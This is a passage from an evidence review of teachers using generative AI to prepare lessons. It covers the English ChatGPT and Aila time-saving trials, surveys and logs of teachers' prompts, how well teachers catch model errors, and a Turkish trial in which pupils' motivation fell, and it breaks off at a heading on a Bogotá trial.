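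Subjects that depend on a particular language or culture are likely to be the hardest for models. *UrduMMLU* (2026) tested models on questions from Urdu education and found that they often scored 25 to 40 points lower on Urdu literature, Urdu language and Islamic studies than on science and mathematics. The study tested question answering rather than lesson writing, but a model that doesn't know a poem can't reliably explain it. A good Urdu science worksheet is poor evidence that the same model can prepare a literature lesson.

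### Have newer models closed the gap?

Newer models probably make fewer grammatical errors, but the studies don show by how much. In none of them did native-speaking teachers compare versions of the same lessons from an older model and a leading model of late 2026. Ratings by native-speaking teachers are especially scarce for Hindi, Urdu and Chinese lessons. *Translating the Force Concept Inventory in the age of AI* (2025), which concerns a widely used physics test, argues that language models translate academic text better than earlier machine translation did, but still calls for accuracy checks. The Kannada edit rate came from a small translation model in early 2025, so it is a poor estimate of how much editing a leading model's output would need today.

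A newer model isn't necessarily better in every language. In the tests by Manoj and colleagues, Llama 4 Maverick averaged 3.19 when writing directly in the Indian languages, slightly less than the older Llama 3.3, which averaged 3.26. When the models wrote in English first, Maverick averaged 3.52 and Llama 3.3 averaged 3.27. The mistakes with taka and Eid came from leading models of 2025, and better grammar wouldn't necessarily prevent them.

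The language of the source material also matters. Manoj and colleagues gave models the same documents in English or in the target language, with English instructions in both cases. In all eight languages tested, their automatic filters rejected less of the output when the source was in the target language. In Punjabi, for example, the rejected share fell from 8.0% to 5.0%. Translating the instructions as well raised the rejected share in five of the eight languages. The test didn't include Kannada, and the filters checked for faults such as repetition and the wrong language, not for incorrect school terms. Still, a Kannada textbook contains *guṇākāra* and *samamiti*, so a model given the relevant page can take them from it.

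## Do teachers save time without losing quality?

In two randomised trials in English schools, teachers with an AI tool reported spending less time on lesson preparation than teachers without it. The evidence on quality is weaker, because one trial compared only 30 lessons and the published summary of the other omits the figures needed to judge its result. The National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER) evaluated both tools for the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF). *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) reports the first trial, and the EEF published the results of the second, on Aila, in October 2026.

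| | ChatGPT trial | Aila trial |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Ten weeks, summer term 2024 | Ten weeks, autumn term 2025 |
| Participants | 259 science teachers, 68 secondary schools | 464 teachers, 108 primary schools |
| Lessons covered | Science, ages 11 to 13 | All subjects, ages 7 to 11 |
| Comparison group | No generative AI | Any AI tool except Aila |
| Weekly preparation with the tool | 56.2 minutes | About 2 hours 30 minutes |
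| Weekly preparation in the comparison group | 81.5 minutes | 3 hours 19 minutes |
| Saving | 25.3 minutes (31%) | About 49 minutes (24%) |
| Share of lessons prepared with the tool | About a third | About 7% |

The percentages are easier to compare than the minutes because the ChatGPT figures cover only science lessons for two year groups, about five hours of teaching a week, while the Aila figures cover a primary teacher's whole timetable. The figure of 86 schools on the Aila project page is the number NFER planned to recruit, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *New trial will find out if Oak’s AI-powered lesson planning tool can*.

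### Two kinds of help

Oak National Academy's Aila drafts a whole lesson. Once the teacher has chosen a learning objective, Aila divides the lesson into smaller parts, which Oak calls "learning cycles". It draws on Oak's library of resources, which teachers and subject experts designed for the national curriculum. In Schools Week's *AI needs to fit around how teachers work* (2026), Oak's chief executive, John Roberts, recalls that Oak launched Aila in 2024 on a separate "labs" website because it saw the tool as an experiment.

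The teachers using ChatGPT had the free version, based on GPT-3.5, and an online guide with six suggested uses, including finding activity ideas, writing practice questions and adapting existing materials. They typically used ChatGPT for one activity in a lesson, most often a set of questions or a quiz.

### How the trials measured time

Teachers in both trials filled in a weekly diary. In its study plan for the first trial, *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, by Roy, Aston and colleagues, defines preparation time as all time spent getting ready for that week's lessons, including evenings and weekends but excluding teaching, marking and administration. The main result covers weeks 6 to 10, so teachers had five weeks to learn the tool first.

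As planned, if a teacher missed one or two of the five weeks, the researchers filled each gap with that teacher's average for the other weeks. For example, a teacher who reported 50, 60 and 70 minutes and missed two weeks would count as having spent 60 minutes in each missing week. Schools received £100 for each participating teacher if they completed all ten weekly diaries.

NFER assigned whole schools to the ChatGPT or comparison group because science departments often plan together, and a teacher using ChatGPT might have shared its output with a colleague who was supposed to avoid it. The analysis also adjusted for how much time each teacher spent on preparation before the trial.

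Random assignment can't correct for bias in how teachers fill in a diary. Teachers knew which group they were in, and those with a tool meant to save time may have given lower estimates of the time they spent. Roy and colleagues also warn that teachers in the comparison group might feel demoralised, since many had probably volunteered out of interest in AI.

The time saved with ChatGPT adds up to 2.1 hours over the five weeks, close to the two-hour difference that Roy and colleagues designed the trial to detect. An effect of this size has a wide margin of error, so the finding that ChatGPT saved time is more reliable than the 31% estimate.

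Both trials received a "high" security rating from the Education Endowment Foundation. The rating reflects how much confidence a trial's design and conduct justify, not how good the tool is, and it offers little reassurance about quality. The Foundation's *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* applies the rating to the time saving and says more cautiously that quality did not appear to be affected.

### What each comparison measures

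The ChatGPT trial measured what teachers gain when they start using AI. Roy and colleagues asked the comparison group to avoid all generative AI because this resembled ordinary planning before ChatGPT's release. They acknowledge that planning without AI was no longer ordinary in 2024, when many teachers were already experimenting with such tools. But Poet and Aston report in *Teachers’ use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time* that few of the participants had used AI to plan lessons before the trial, so the comparison group gave up little.

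The Aila trial measured how much time Aila saved beyond what teachers could already save with other AI tools. If a comparison teacher already saved half an hour a week with ChatGPT, the trial would count only the time that Aila saved beyond that half-hour. The 24% saving therefore does not show that Aila helps less than ChatGPT did, and it might have been larger against a group that used no AI.

### What the blind panel reviewed

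NFER also collected lesson materials from teachers in the ChatGPT trial and had other science teachers rank them. The panel had five members, three of whom had taught science for more than 20 years, and they did not know which lessons came from which group. Under the study plan, two members scored each lesson out of 20, with up to five points for each of four criteria:

- clarity
- how well the activities engaged pupils and checked their understanding
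- suitability for the age and ability of the class
- quality and accuracy of the science

The panel then met to discuss the scores and put all the lessons in a single order.

Miller reports in *History with HAL 9000* that a panel was meant to rank 40 lessons but ranked 15 from each group because teachers sent in fewer than expected. Teachers also chose which lessons to send. NFER's *Teacher Choices Trial Summaries* warns that they probably submitted their best, so the ranking may reveal little about ordinary lessons prepared in a hurry.

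The panel reviewed the materials as teachers had used them in class, after any corrections. In three cases where reviewers questioned the science, the researchers checked the teachers' ChatGPT transcripts and found no errors in them. In planning the study, the researchers assumed that the ChatGPT group would use ChatGPT for the lessons they submitted. If ChatGPT supplied only a quiz for some of those lessons, the panel was mostly comparing teachers' own work with that of other teachers in those cases.

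Teachers' opinions of their materials were similar to the panel's result. Of the 69 who answered the final survey, 52% thought the quality of their resources was about the same with ChatGPT, 26% thought it was higher and 22% slightly lower.

### "No evidence of a difference" and "no worse"

The panel's ranking gave "no evidence" that quality differed, which is a weaker result than showing that the ChatGPT lessons were no worse. The trial's ISRCTN registry entry, *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (2024), gives the hypothesis that quality in the two groups "will not be equal". In a test of this kind, the groups are presumed equal unless the data show otherwise, and a small sample seldom reveals a difference even when one exists.

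To show that lessons are no worse, researchers first choose the largest loss of quality they would accept. They then calculate a confidence interval, the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data, and check whether it excludes any larger loss. Suppose they would accept a loss of 1 point on the panel's 20-point scale. Three possible results show how one of the two conclusions can hold without the other.

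| Difference in average score (AI group minus comparison group) | Confidence interval | Evidence of a difference? | Shown to be no worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 points | −2.5 to +1.5 | No | No |
| −0.1 points | −0.6 to +0.4 | No | Yes |
| −0.5 points | −0.9 to −0.1 | Yes | Yes |

In the first case, the AI lessons could be 2.5 points worse, but the study was too small to tell whether they were. In the last case, they are measurably worse, but by less than the maximum the researchers had decided to accept.

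The ChatGPT trial could have missed a substantial loss of quality. Its planned statistical test, the Mann–Whitney U test, pairs every ChatGPT lesson with every comparison lesson and counts how often each group scores higher. With 15 lessons in each group, there are 225 pairs, and one group would have to score higher in at least 161 of them (72%) for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. The trial would therefore have found no evidence of a difference even if the comparison lessons had scored higher in two-thirds of the pairs. With the planned total of 40 lessons, the threshold would still have been about 68%.

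NFER's summary gives no confidence interval for quality. Whittaker's *Using ChatGPT can cut lesson planning by 31%* quotes the evaluators as saying the finding is promising but needs caution because the sample was limited. Becky Francis, the Foundation's chief executive, goes further and says the two trials have shown that AI can save time "without harming quality", but the first trial doesn't establish that.

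The Education Endowment Foundation reports that independent teachers assessed resources from both groups in the Aila trial, and that those from the Aila group were "no worse". But its summary doesn't give the number of resources assessed, the largest loss of quality the researchers would have accepted, or the confidence interval. Without these figures, a reader can't tell whether the trial ruled out a loss that would matter in class.

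The low use of Aila also makes the result hard to interpret. If the assessed lessons were typical of the Aila group's teaching, teachers would have prepared only about 7% of them with Aila. Even if that 7% were one standard deviation worse than the rest, the group's average would fall by only 0.07 SD, which a trial of this size would be unlikely to detect. The result would be more informative if teachers had planned most of the assessed lessons with Aila.

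Both panels judged documents, and neither trial tested pupils. The Education Endowment Foundation's next trial will add lesson observations. It will test a short guide to Microsoft Copilot in colleges in England from February to May 2027, according to the Foundation's *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend*.

### A quarter of the time from 7% of the lessons

The Aila trial's time saving is surprisingly large given how little teachers used the tool. If the comparison group had spread its 199 minutes of weekly preparation evenly over all lessons, 7% of the lessons would account for about 14 minutes. Teachers in the Aila group saved 49 minutes, three and a half times as much. I calculated this comparison from the published averages, and the trial did not test it, but something other than an even cut in preparation time must be involved.

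Hills and Henkel write that the entire saving came from those 7% of lessons, and Roberts points out that planning a lesson from scratch is very time-consuming. Teachers may therefore have used Aila for their slowest lessons. To explain the whole saving, those lessons would have to take more than four times as long to prepare without Aila as the others, even if Aila eliminated their preparation time. If Aila only halved that time, they would have to take about 13 times as long.

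A factor of 13 is less implausible than it sounds. If a primary teacher gives 25 lessons a week, 7% is 1.75 lessons, and a saving of 49 minutes is 28 minutes for each of them. That is close to the 30 minutes per lesson that a teacher quoted in Oak National Academy's *AI experiments* expects to save. Without Aila, each new lesson would take 56 minutes, leaving about four minutes for each of the others. That could be enough to look over last year's slides, but not to make any real adaptations.

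Other explanations could account for part of the saving:

- **Other AI tools.** Both groups could use them, but encouragement to plan with Aila may have led teachers to try other tools as well. Many teachers in the trial preferred other AI tools to Aila. If this happened, part of the saving came from using AI more generally.
- **Access to Oak's material.** NFER asked both groups not to look for new resources on Oak's website. The Aila group could still benefit from Oak's library through Aila, while comparison teachers who normally relied on the website may have had to spend longer searching elsewhere.
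- **Reuse.** A quiz or lesson structure from Aila could have saved time on later lessons that teachers didn't count as prepared with it.
- **Reporting.** Teachers who expected Aila to save time may have underestimated how long they spent on preparation.
- **Chance.** The true saving could be well below 49 minutes. The Foundation's summary gives no confidence interval for it.

The time saved in the ChatGPT trial is also puzzling, though less so. If preparation time were spread evenly across lessons, the third of lessons that used ChatGPT would normally take about 27 of the 81.5 minutes. Teachers saved 25 minutes, so ChatGPT would have removed over 90% of the work for those lessons, although it typically helped with only one activity in each. Access to Oak's library can't explain that. Teachers in both trials may have used AI for their slowest tasks, or reported lower times because they had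 the tool.

Teachers who used Aila more also saved more time, and the Foundation found the same pattern after excluding the first week and the half-term break. This suggests that the savings were not due only to how teachers reported their time. However, teachers chose how often to use Aila, and those who planned more new lessons had both more reason to use it and more time to save.

Slow lessons probably account for the largest part of the 49-minute reduction, but the published comparison uses weekly totals, so it can't confirm this. The random assignment supports the conclusion that offering teachers Aila reduced the preparation time they reported, but it doesn't show that Aila's drafts saved all 49 minutes. The Foundation calls for research into which tasks teachers use Aila for.

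### Falling use and mixed opinions

Use declined over the ten weeks in both trials. In the Aila trial, 81% of teachers in the group used the tool at least once, but few used it regularly. The Foundation suggests this was because they seldom needed to plan a whole lesson from scratch, already had their own ways of planning, and had to adapt what Aila produced. NFER had recruited only teachers who expected to create at least some resources from scratch, so schools that buy in a complete curriculum might use Aila even less.

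The ChatGPT teachers had similar reasons. Many of their resources were ready before the trial began, and the free version at the time couldn't produce images and offered few output formats. More recent tools have removed some of these obstacles. Aila can now also write glossaries, tasks and quizzes for a lesson that a teacher has already planned, but these changes don't give a teacher with good slides a reason to start again.

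In both trials, teachers who were less confident in their subject saved more time, as did those who were more confident with technology. In the Aila trial, teachers newer to the profession also benefited more, and Tes' *Oak's AI tool cuts planning time but mixed views on effectiveness* (2026) reports that they were more likely than experienced colleagues to create lesson plans with the tool. Poet and Aston point out that generated material needs checking for accuracy, which can be a bigger task for teachers who are unsure of the subject. Some of these teachers' extra saving could therefore reflect less thorough checking, but the trial did not test this.

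Teachers liked ChatGPT more than Aila. In the ChatGPT group, three-quarters of the teachers who answered the final survey thought the tool had improved their lesson planning, and 78% intended to keep using it, typically for some lessons only. But only about half of the group's 129 teachers answered, and the keenest may have been the most likely to do so. In the Aila trial, fewer than one in five teachers felt the tool had meaningfully changed their teaching or planning. Some found it easy to use, well matched to the curriculum and helpful for unfamiliar topics. The Foundation suggests that many were already confident planners when the trial began, which would have left less for Aila to change.

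### What users report outside the trials

Oak National Academy reports that over half of the teachers it surveyed said Aila was making them think differently about how they plan lessons, compared with fewer than one in five in the trial. The questions were worded differently, but the gap probably also arises because Oak surveyed teachers who had chosen to use Aila, while the trial included teachers who tried it once and gave up.

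The 2024–25 evaluation of Oak by ImpactEd Group has a similar limitation. Its time savings are self-reported, without a randomly assigned comparison group, and cover all of Oak's resources, including ready-made lessons that involve no AI, so they can't confirm or contradict the 49 minutes. The evaluation also reports that by October 2025, 42,160 teachers had used Aila to create and download 191,765 resources, or between four and five each on average. Since one lesson can require several resources, many of these teachers may have planned only a lesson or two with Aila, much like those in the trial.

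Shiksha Copilot's users reported saving two hours a week, but that figure also lacks a comparison group. Even when teachers do save preparation time, they may not work fewer hours. Teachers who used ChatGPT often spent the time they saved on other planning, teaching tasks or marking, although some reduced their overall workload. *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'* (Kenney, 2026) reports a survey in which half of the teachers felt that AI had lightened their workload and one in ten felt that it had added to it, but only a third reported working fewer hours.

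## How do teachers choose, check and adapt generated material?

Most American teachers now use AI in their work, usually to request finished products such as quizzes and worksheets. Researchers know much less about what teachers do with the results, because logs record what teachers type, but much of the checking and rewriting happens outside the AI tool. The little evidence on whether teachers notice errors is not reassuring.

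### How many teachers plan with AI

In the Walton Family Foundation and Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025), 60% of teachers said they had used AI in their job at least once in 2024–25. The question gave "chatbots, adaptive learning systems, or other interactive AI platforms" as examples, so a teacher whose class practises on adaptive mathematics software could say yes without ever generating a lesson. Only 37% used AI at least once a month to prepare to teach.

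RAND asked American teachers of English, mathematics and science whether they used AI for planning or teaching, and in 2023–24 a quarter said they did. Of these, 64% used it only for planning, 11% only introduced it to pupils and 25% did both, according to eSchool News (2025), so about 22% of all the teachers planned with it. Route Fifty's *State leaders can shape responsible AI use in schools, report finds* (2025) reports that the share using AI for planning or teaching had risen to 53% by spring 2025.

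Surveys that count occasional use give higher figures. In EdWeek Research Center surveys, 61% of teachers used AI at least "a little" in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier, as Langreo (2026) reports in *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here's Why*. In a 2026 poll of 11,500 educators by the online marketplace TPT, 80% reported using AI, but 22% had tried it only once or twice, according to THE Journal's *80% of Teachers Are Using AI Tools in the Classroom* (2026). About a fifth of the poll's respondents were administrators or support staff.

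Ash and Senseman report in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* that, of the 2,069 public-school teachers in Gallup's 2026 survey, 18% had formal guidance from their school on using AI for at least one of ten tasks, 48% had only informal guidance and 34% had none. Existing guidance often neither encourages nor discourages AI use. Most teachers therefore decide for themselves what to delegate to AI and how carefully to check the output.

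### What teachers request

An early account comes from Keppler, Sinchaisri and Snyder, in *Backwards Planning with Generative AI*, who followed 24 American public-school teachers through the 2023–24 school year. All of them were new to the technology. After a short practice session, each teacher spent 15 minutes using GPT-4 for their own work while a researcher watched. They entered 201 prompts, which fell into four main groups:

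- **Make for me (55%):** finished content, such as a quiz or a set of problems.
- **Iterate with me (15.5%):** advice, or help with rethinking an idea, as from a colleague.
- **Find for me (15%):** existing facts, quotations or resources.
- **Jumpstart for me (10.5%):** a first version of something long, such as a project or a unit plan.

The remaining prompts only tested what the model could do. In May 2024, 17 of the teachers answered a follow-up survey. Six used AI and reported getting more done or saving time, six used it without such a gain, and five did not use it. The two groups of users started the year with a similar mix of requests, but their habits diverged between January and May. The table gives the average change in how often they made each kind of request, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (weekly).

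| Kind of request | Users who reported higher productivity | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Make for me | +0.2 | +1.0 |
| Find for me | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Jumpstart for me | +1.0 | +0.4 |
| Iterate with me | +1.2 | −0.2 |

Keppler and colleagues suggest that a teacher who asks for a quiz can save time only on that quiz, while a teacher who asks for advice may replace a poor activity with a better one. In another version of the paper, *The Teacher's Knapsack* (2024), they conclude that replacing tasks will raise productivity more than speeding up existing ones. This conclusion fits Trust and Maloy's advice to use a chatbot as a source of ideas.

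The pattern is only suggestive because each group had six teachers. The causation could also be reversed, since teachers who already find AI useful may consult it more. At least four of the users who reported no productivity gain still thought the quality of their work had improved.

Later studies use platform logs to cover far more teachers. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Instructional Dialogue*, used a language model to classify more than 140,000 messages from a platform for teachers. Creating or adapting content came up in 76% of conversations, assessment and feedback in 47%, and tailoring teaching to pupils' needs in 43%. Many conversations covered several of these.

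In *How Highly Active K-12 Educators Are Using AI Tools Like MagicSchool*, Martinez Claeys, Ribeiro and colleagues studied about 87,000 American educators, the most active 5% of MagicSchool's users. These educators used a general chatbot most often, in about 18% of conversations, followed by a tool that rewrites a text for a different length or reading level. They used the rewriting tool at least twice as often as the lesson-plan tool, which suggests that adapting existing material is an important use of AI. If the original text comes from the curriculum, the model also has less room to depart from it.

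Elementary teachers relied more on tools for rewriting and emails, while teachers of older pupils relied more on tools for feedback, quizzes and worksheets. Even these heavy users may not have used the platform very often, since the threshold for the top 5% was 52 separate days in about two and a half years.

### Second prompts and what they correct

Teachers in the Turkish trial typically sent two prompts per conversation, but some teachers revise more. Walkington, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Should there be a teacher in-the-loop?*, studied seven American mathematics teachers who used GPT-4o to adapt textbook problems to their pupils' interests. The teachers produced 143 problems, averaging 3.9 prompts and about four minutes per problem.

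After the first request for each problem, the teachers sent 415 further prompts. The most common kind (105 prompts) named a particular brand, game or celebrity, or changed a detail such as the flavour of a snack. Another 64 asked for a more believable setting, such as replacing curtain rods with something 12-year-olds would buy. Dozens more corrected unrealistic numbers, with one teacher pointing out that "You cannot have half a coin." Only 16 concerned the difficulty or clarity of the mathematics, probably because the original problems came from a published curriculum. Teachers also removed an influencer with a poor reputation and a problem that tracked someone's weight.

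These teachers may have checked more carefully than most because they had two hours of training, and researchers watched them work and asked them to explain their choices. One new version of a ten-problem assignment would take about 40 minutes. Walkington and colleagues had hoped that teachers would write four versions of each problem, but found this impractical. Pupils gave slightly higher ratings to problems that had taken three to five prompts, though the harder problems may have needed more prompts.

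In *Secondary mathematics teachers' experiences of using ChatGPT*, Kwon and Ko (2024) studied Korean teachers who used ChatGPT 3.5 to write probability questions. Of the 19 whose conversations were available, five accepted ChatGPT's answer or followed it with an unrelated request, five asked for a simple variation, five added conditions, and four gave specific corrections or challenged the model. Most first prompts left out the purpose of the question, and many teachers then complained that the results were too easy.

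*Generative AI in K-12 Classrooms* (2026) found that frequent users of Colleague AI, a platform for teachers, were more likely than lighter users to continue a conversation after a response. Practice may make follow-ups more likely, but teachers who get more from a conversation may also be more likely to keep using the tool.

### What teachers keep for themselves

Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026), in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, interviewed 13 teachers in Punjab, Pakistan. Nine accepted AI drafts of lesson plans or substantial help with them, but none accepted AI-drafted learning objectives. Eight of those nine let AI only suggest or format objectives. Shiksha Copilot's curators considered the objectives the weakest part of its English drafts.

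Farooq and colleagues explain the pattern by arguing that teachers delegate part of a task when they can check the result against a standard outside the model, such as a textbook or marking scheme. For example, a teacher who has set the objectives can check the activities against them. Similarly, teachers who would accept AI marking wanted to give the model the marking criteria first.

The explanation doesn't account for several government-school teachers who refused to let AI mark quizzes that had answer keys, because they expected pupils to look for signs of the teacher's own effort. Teachers also need time and subject knowledge to check a draft, and private schools gave them more support for this than government schools did. The study relies on what teachers said they did or would do, so it can't show how thoroughly they check.

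### Well-rated plans that teachers seldom used

In 2024, Pakistan's education ministry and the company Taleemabad introduced AI-generated lesson plans in 341 public schools in Islamabad, with 4,044 teachers and nearly 98,000 pupils. The programme also included online training and classroom coaching. EdTech Hub, a research partnership that evaluated the plans, found that teachers consistently rated the plans better than their own, but platform data showed low or inconsistent use.

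Many teachers found the scripted lessons and fixed pace restrictive. Experienced teachers often adapted the plans or abandoned them when they clashed with exam timetables or classroom conditions, while newer teachers valued the step-by-step support. EdTech Hub reports that 3,423 teachers, about 85%, opened at least three plans, and treats this as a meaningful shift in adoption. This is generous, because three plans cover very little of a school year and opening a plan doesn't mean teaching from it.

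Adam and Lester raise a similar concern about centrally prepared plans, which can reduce teachers' workload but may also reduce their autonomy. They also describe South Korea's AI-powered digital textbooks, which fewer than 30% of schools adopted after complaints about rushed implementation, poor training and extra work.

Taleemabad's later tool, Lesson Genie, gives teachers more control because they request each plan themselves. Burgess describes a trial of about 100 days in Pakistani schools where one teacher often teaches several grades in one room. The tool spread from 17 head teachers to 200 teachers, mostly through colleagues' recommendations. It generated 514 plans, an average of 2.6 per teacher, so many teachers probably tried it only a few times.

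Burgess also reports 36 daily users. An average of 36 over 100 days would mean 3,600 visits for 514 plans, so either the figure describes a busy period or most visits didn't produce a plan. Planning time reportedly fell from about an hour to one or two minutes, but the hour is teachers' own estimate of the whole task, while the one or two minutes appear to leave out the time they then spent reviewing and adapting the plan. The trial also had no comparison group.

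Teachers noticed that Lesson Genie sometimes planned the wrong lesson because their textbooks had different page numbers from the tool's version. Taleemabad then let teachers send a photograph of the page to confirm the match. Teachers also asked for revision plans before exams and timings for each activity, and the developers added both.

In a parallel trial in Rwanda, the 13 teachers used Tari, another WhatsApp assistant, mostly for help with English, the official language of instruction. Its developers had expected requests for lesson plans. Between 30% and 40% of conversations now include a request for a translation, and some teachers rehearsed their pronunciation before pupils arrived.

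### What an unedited draft can mean

Edit logs can make teachers look less critical than they are. Shiksha Copilot's users edited very few plans on the platform, but many described adapting them mentally. Burgess describes a third trial in Tanzania, where official policy requires lesson plans on paper. Teachers there have to copy generated plans out by hand, and any changes they make as they write leave no digital record. A teacher who rejects a draft altogether also leaves no edits.

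Kwon and Ko's study shows the same problem with chat records: counting only the errors that teachers reported to ChatGPT would have understated how critical they were. Only one of the 19 teachers mentioned an error in the chat, but many raised mathematical errors in the survey afterwards. One teacher who received a muddled question about a coin-flipping game told the researchers that it contained inaccurate statements and did not intend to use it. Of all 22 teachers, ten intended to use their final question, ten did not and two were neutral.

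A long conversation is weak evidence of careful checking. A teacher may add a prompt to the log by asking for a different brand of snack, without checking the answer. To learn what teachers change, researchers would have to compare the generated draft with the lesson the teacher gives.

### Do teachers catch the errors?

Many schools and developers rely on teachers to catch a model's mistakes. The most direct evidence, which comes from trainee teachers, suggests that this safeguard is weak. In *Exploring the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Math Education* (Kim, Park and Joung, 2025), trainees examined mathematics problems written by ChatGPT. They did well at confirming that error-free problems were correct, but struggled to find and correct errors in the others.

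The first result is less reassuring than it sounds, because a reviewer who approves everything will be right about every error-free problem. A proper test measures both the share of faulty items the reviewer catches and the share of sound items the reviewer wrongly rejects. Sawyer and Aga describe an earlier study in which trainee elementary teachers accepted ChatGPT's tasks as perfect and hardly changed them, and one trainee compared the chatbot to a calculator.

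These studies do not establish how well practising teachers detect errors in generated material. Kwon and Ko worked with practising teachers but did not plant errors, so the total number of errors is unknown. A better experiment would give practising teachers worksheets with known errors to check at a realistic pace, and report how detection varies with experience and subject knowledge.

The share of errors that teachers catch matters even when a model is usually right. In the earlier example of a model with 98% accuracy, about a third of 20-question quizzes contained an error. A teacher who catches half of the errors lowers this to about 18%, and one who catches nine in ten lowers it to about 4%. The share caught probably also depends on the type of fault, since missing content is harder to notice than a wrong answer key.

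Walkington and colleagues stress that including a teacher in the process doesn't guarantee that the material will be checked, or that the checking will work. The teacher needs to know what to look for, and must have enough time and a tool that allows revisions.

### The teachers who gain most

The teachers who benefit most from a draft may be those least able to judge it. In the English trials, teachers who were less confident in their subject saved more time, and newer teachers in Islamabad particularly valued the scripted plans. In Tanzania, staff shortages mean that teachers often teach subjects they never trained in. One teacher there used to pay 20,000 shillings per trip to another town for help with an unfamiliar subject. AI made those trips unnecessary, but the teacher no longer talks to someone who might correct a mistake.

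Such mistakes can also spread when teachers share materials. Seven Tanzanian teachers prepared materials with AI that teachers in two other districts then used. If each recipient assumes that a colleague has already checked a worksheet, sharing it saves time but doesn't lead to any more checking.

Still, a teacher without specialist training would also make mistakes when writing the lesson alone, and a generated draft may contain fewer. A long career doesn't guarantee subject knowledge, since an experienced biology teacher may be a beginner in physics. Schools therefore have reason to match reviewers to subjects and give them time to review.

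Farooq and colleagues propose that tools ask for the relevant textbook page or marking scheme before they generate anything, and display it beside the draft. Teachers could then easily spot a lesson written for the wrong page. A plausible but faulty explanation would be harder to catch, especially if the textbook doesn't cover the point, so the teacher would still need to know the subject or ask someone who does.

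## What happens to students' motivation and learning?

Two randomised trials offer the most direct evidence on how pupils fare when their teachers prepare lessons with generative AI, and their results seem at first to conflict. In the Turkish trial, on which Kirschner bases his warning, pupils lost motivation. In the Bogotá trial, early tests suggest that pupils learned more mathematics, but the figures come from a small, non-random selection of schools. The English time trials did not test pupils.

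### Lower motivation in Turkey

Sungu and colleagues ran their ten-week experiment in a chain of private middle and high schools in spring 2025. They gave randomly chosen teachers an assistant built on GPT-4o and customised to the national curriculum, while the rest carried on as usual. Some teachers with the tool also got weekly reminders showing how much they had used it, according to Kirschner. About two-thirds of teachers' conversations with the tool were about producing material such as lecture notes, homework, exams and syllabi. Teachers asked much less often for help with pupils' misconceptions or with adapting lessons to different abilities.

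Published accounts differ on the trial's size. Kirschner gives 14 schools, 193 teachers, 2,816 pupils and more than 14,000 "student-course observations", each covering one pupil in one course. Barshay also gives 193 teachers, with more than 2,800 pupils. But Edutopia's *With AI Lessons, Students Sense Your Absence*, from November 2026, gives 24 schools, more than 500 teachers and about 14,000 pupils. The 14,000 is probably the number of observations, since 2,816 pupils taking five courses each would produce about that many. The extra schools and teachers could come from an expanded version of the study, or from participants the researchers left out of the analysis.

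Pupils whose teachers had the tool rated their courses as less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Together, these ratings measure intrinsic motivation, the wish to learn something for its own sake. It fell by 0.11 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 46th.

Average exam results did not change significantly. Outsiders administered the standardised exams, so differences in how teachers grade can't explain the result. However, Pedro (2026) points out in *AI Can Make Teachers More Productive. But What About The Students?* that scores were already remarkably high in both groups. An exam that most pupils find easy can't show much improvement and can also miss a modest loss, so the lack of a significant change is weak evidence that pupils learned as much as before.

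### The pupils of lower-performing teachers

Among pupils of lower-performing teachers, exam results fell by 0.129 SD and confidence by 0.183 SD. These losses would move a median pupil to about the 45th percentile for exam results and the 43rd for confidence. Pupils of stronger teachers showed no reliable harm and may have gained slightly. Kirschner concludes that the technology widened the differences between teachers that it was promoted as a way to make up for.

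Sungu and colleagues classed teachers as "lower-performing" based on the marks their pupils had earned before the experiment, so a good teacher with a struggling class could fall into this group. The finding may therefore be partly about struggling pupils, who might depend more on a teacher's explanations and lose more when those get worse. The exams were also easy, so if the pupils of higher-performing teachers were closest to full marks, some of them could have learned less without losing any marks, and the harm would have shown up only where scores were lower.

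Kirschner also worries about fairness. He cites research in which low-achieving pupils were twice as likely as high-achieving ones to have an ineffective teacher, and argues that children with little support at home would suffer most if AI weakened teaching. But he acknowledges that the trial did not measure family income. The trial also took place in private schools, so whether poorer pupils would lose more is still unknown.

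### Why pupils may have lost interest

The leading explanation for the drop in motivation is Sungu's suggestion that teachers lose their personal voice. Kirschner describes that voice as a teacher's examples, humour, stories and ways of explaining difficult ideas, which a model replaces with smooth, generic prose. According to Edutopia, pupils may respond to the difference even if they don't know AI produced the lesson. This explanation would fit a general fall in motivation, since strong teachers can lose their personal voice too, but it doesn't explain why exam results fell only among pupils of lower-performing teachers.

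Sungu suspects that the exam results arose because stronger teachers revise the output, while weaker ones use it unchanged. This is plausible, but the usage data don't confirm it, because the typical conversation length of two prompts isn't broken down by stronger and weaker teachers.

Pedro adds that teachers develop their expertise by thinking their lessons through, so those who stop could get worse over the years. But ten weeks is a short time for a skill to fade, so any harm in this trial more likely came from lessons that teachers hadn't thought through.

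Sungu and colleagues did not observe classrooms or examine the generated materials, so other causes are possible. For example, teachers who can produce an exercise in seconds may set more of them, and pupils may enjoy a course with more worksheets less. The material may also have been duller than the textbook it replaced.

The drop in students' motivation was larger when their teachers had used AI heavily before the trial. This is surprising because Barshay reports that teachers in the comparison group were free to use other AI tools. Heavy users in both groups could keep using AI, so their lessons should have been more alike. Perhaps heavy users with the new assistant handed over more of their preparation to it than they had to other tools. Over the trial, teachers with more experience of AI also became more pessimistic about its effect on learning, while those with less became more optimistic.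 The teachers who became more pessimistic may have noticed the loss of interest that their pupils reported.

As in the Aila trial, the comparison group could use other AI, so the result applies only to this assistant. If other AI tools also reduce motivation, the full loss is greater than 0.11 SD. But the comparison teachers may have chosen better tools or used them more sparingly, so much of the loss could be due to this assistant or how teachers used it.

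Sungu and colleagues assigned the tool to individual teachers, so a teacher who had it could pass a worksheet to one who didn't, and this could also have hidden part of the effect. But many pupils probably had some teachers with the tool and some without, which makes it less likely that differences between pupils explain the result.

### Higher mathematics scores in Bogotá

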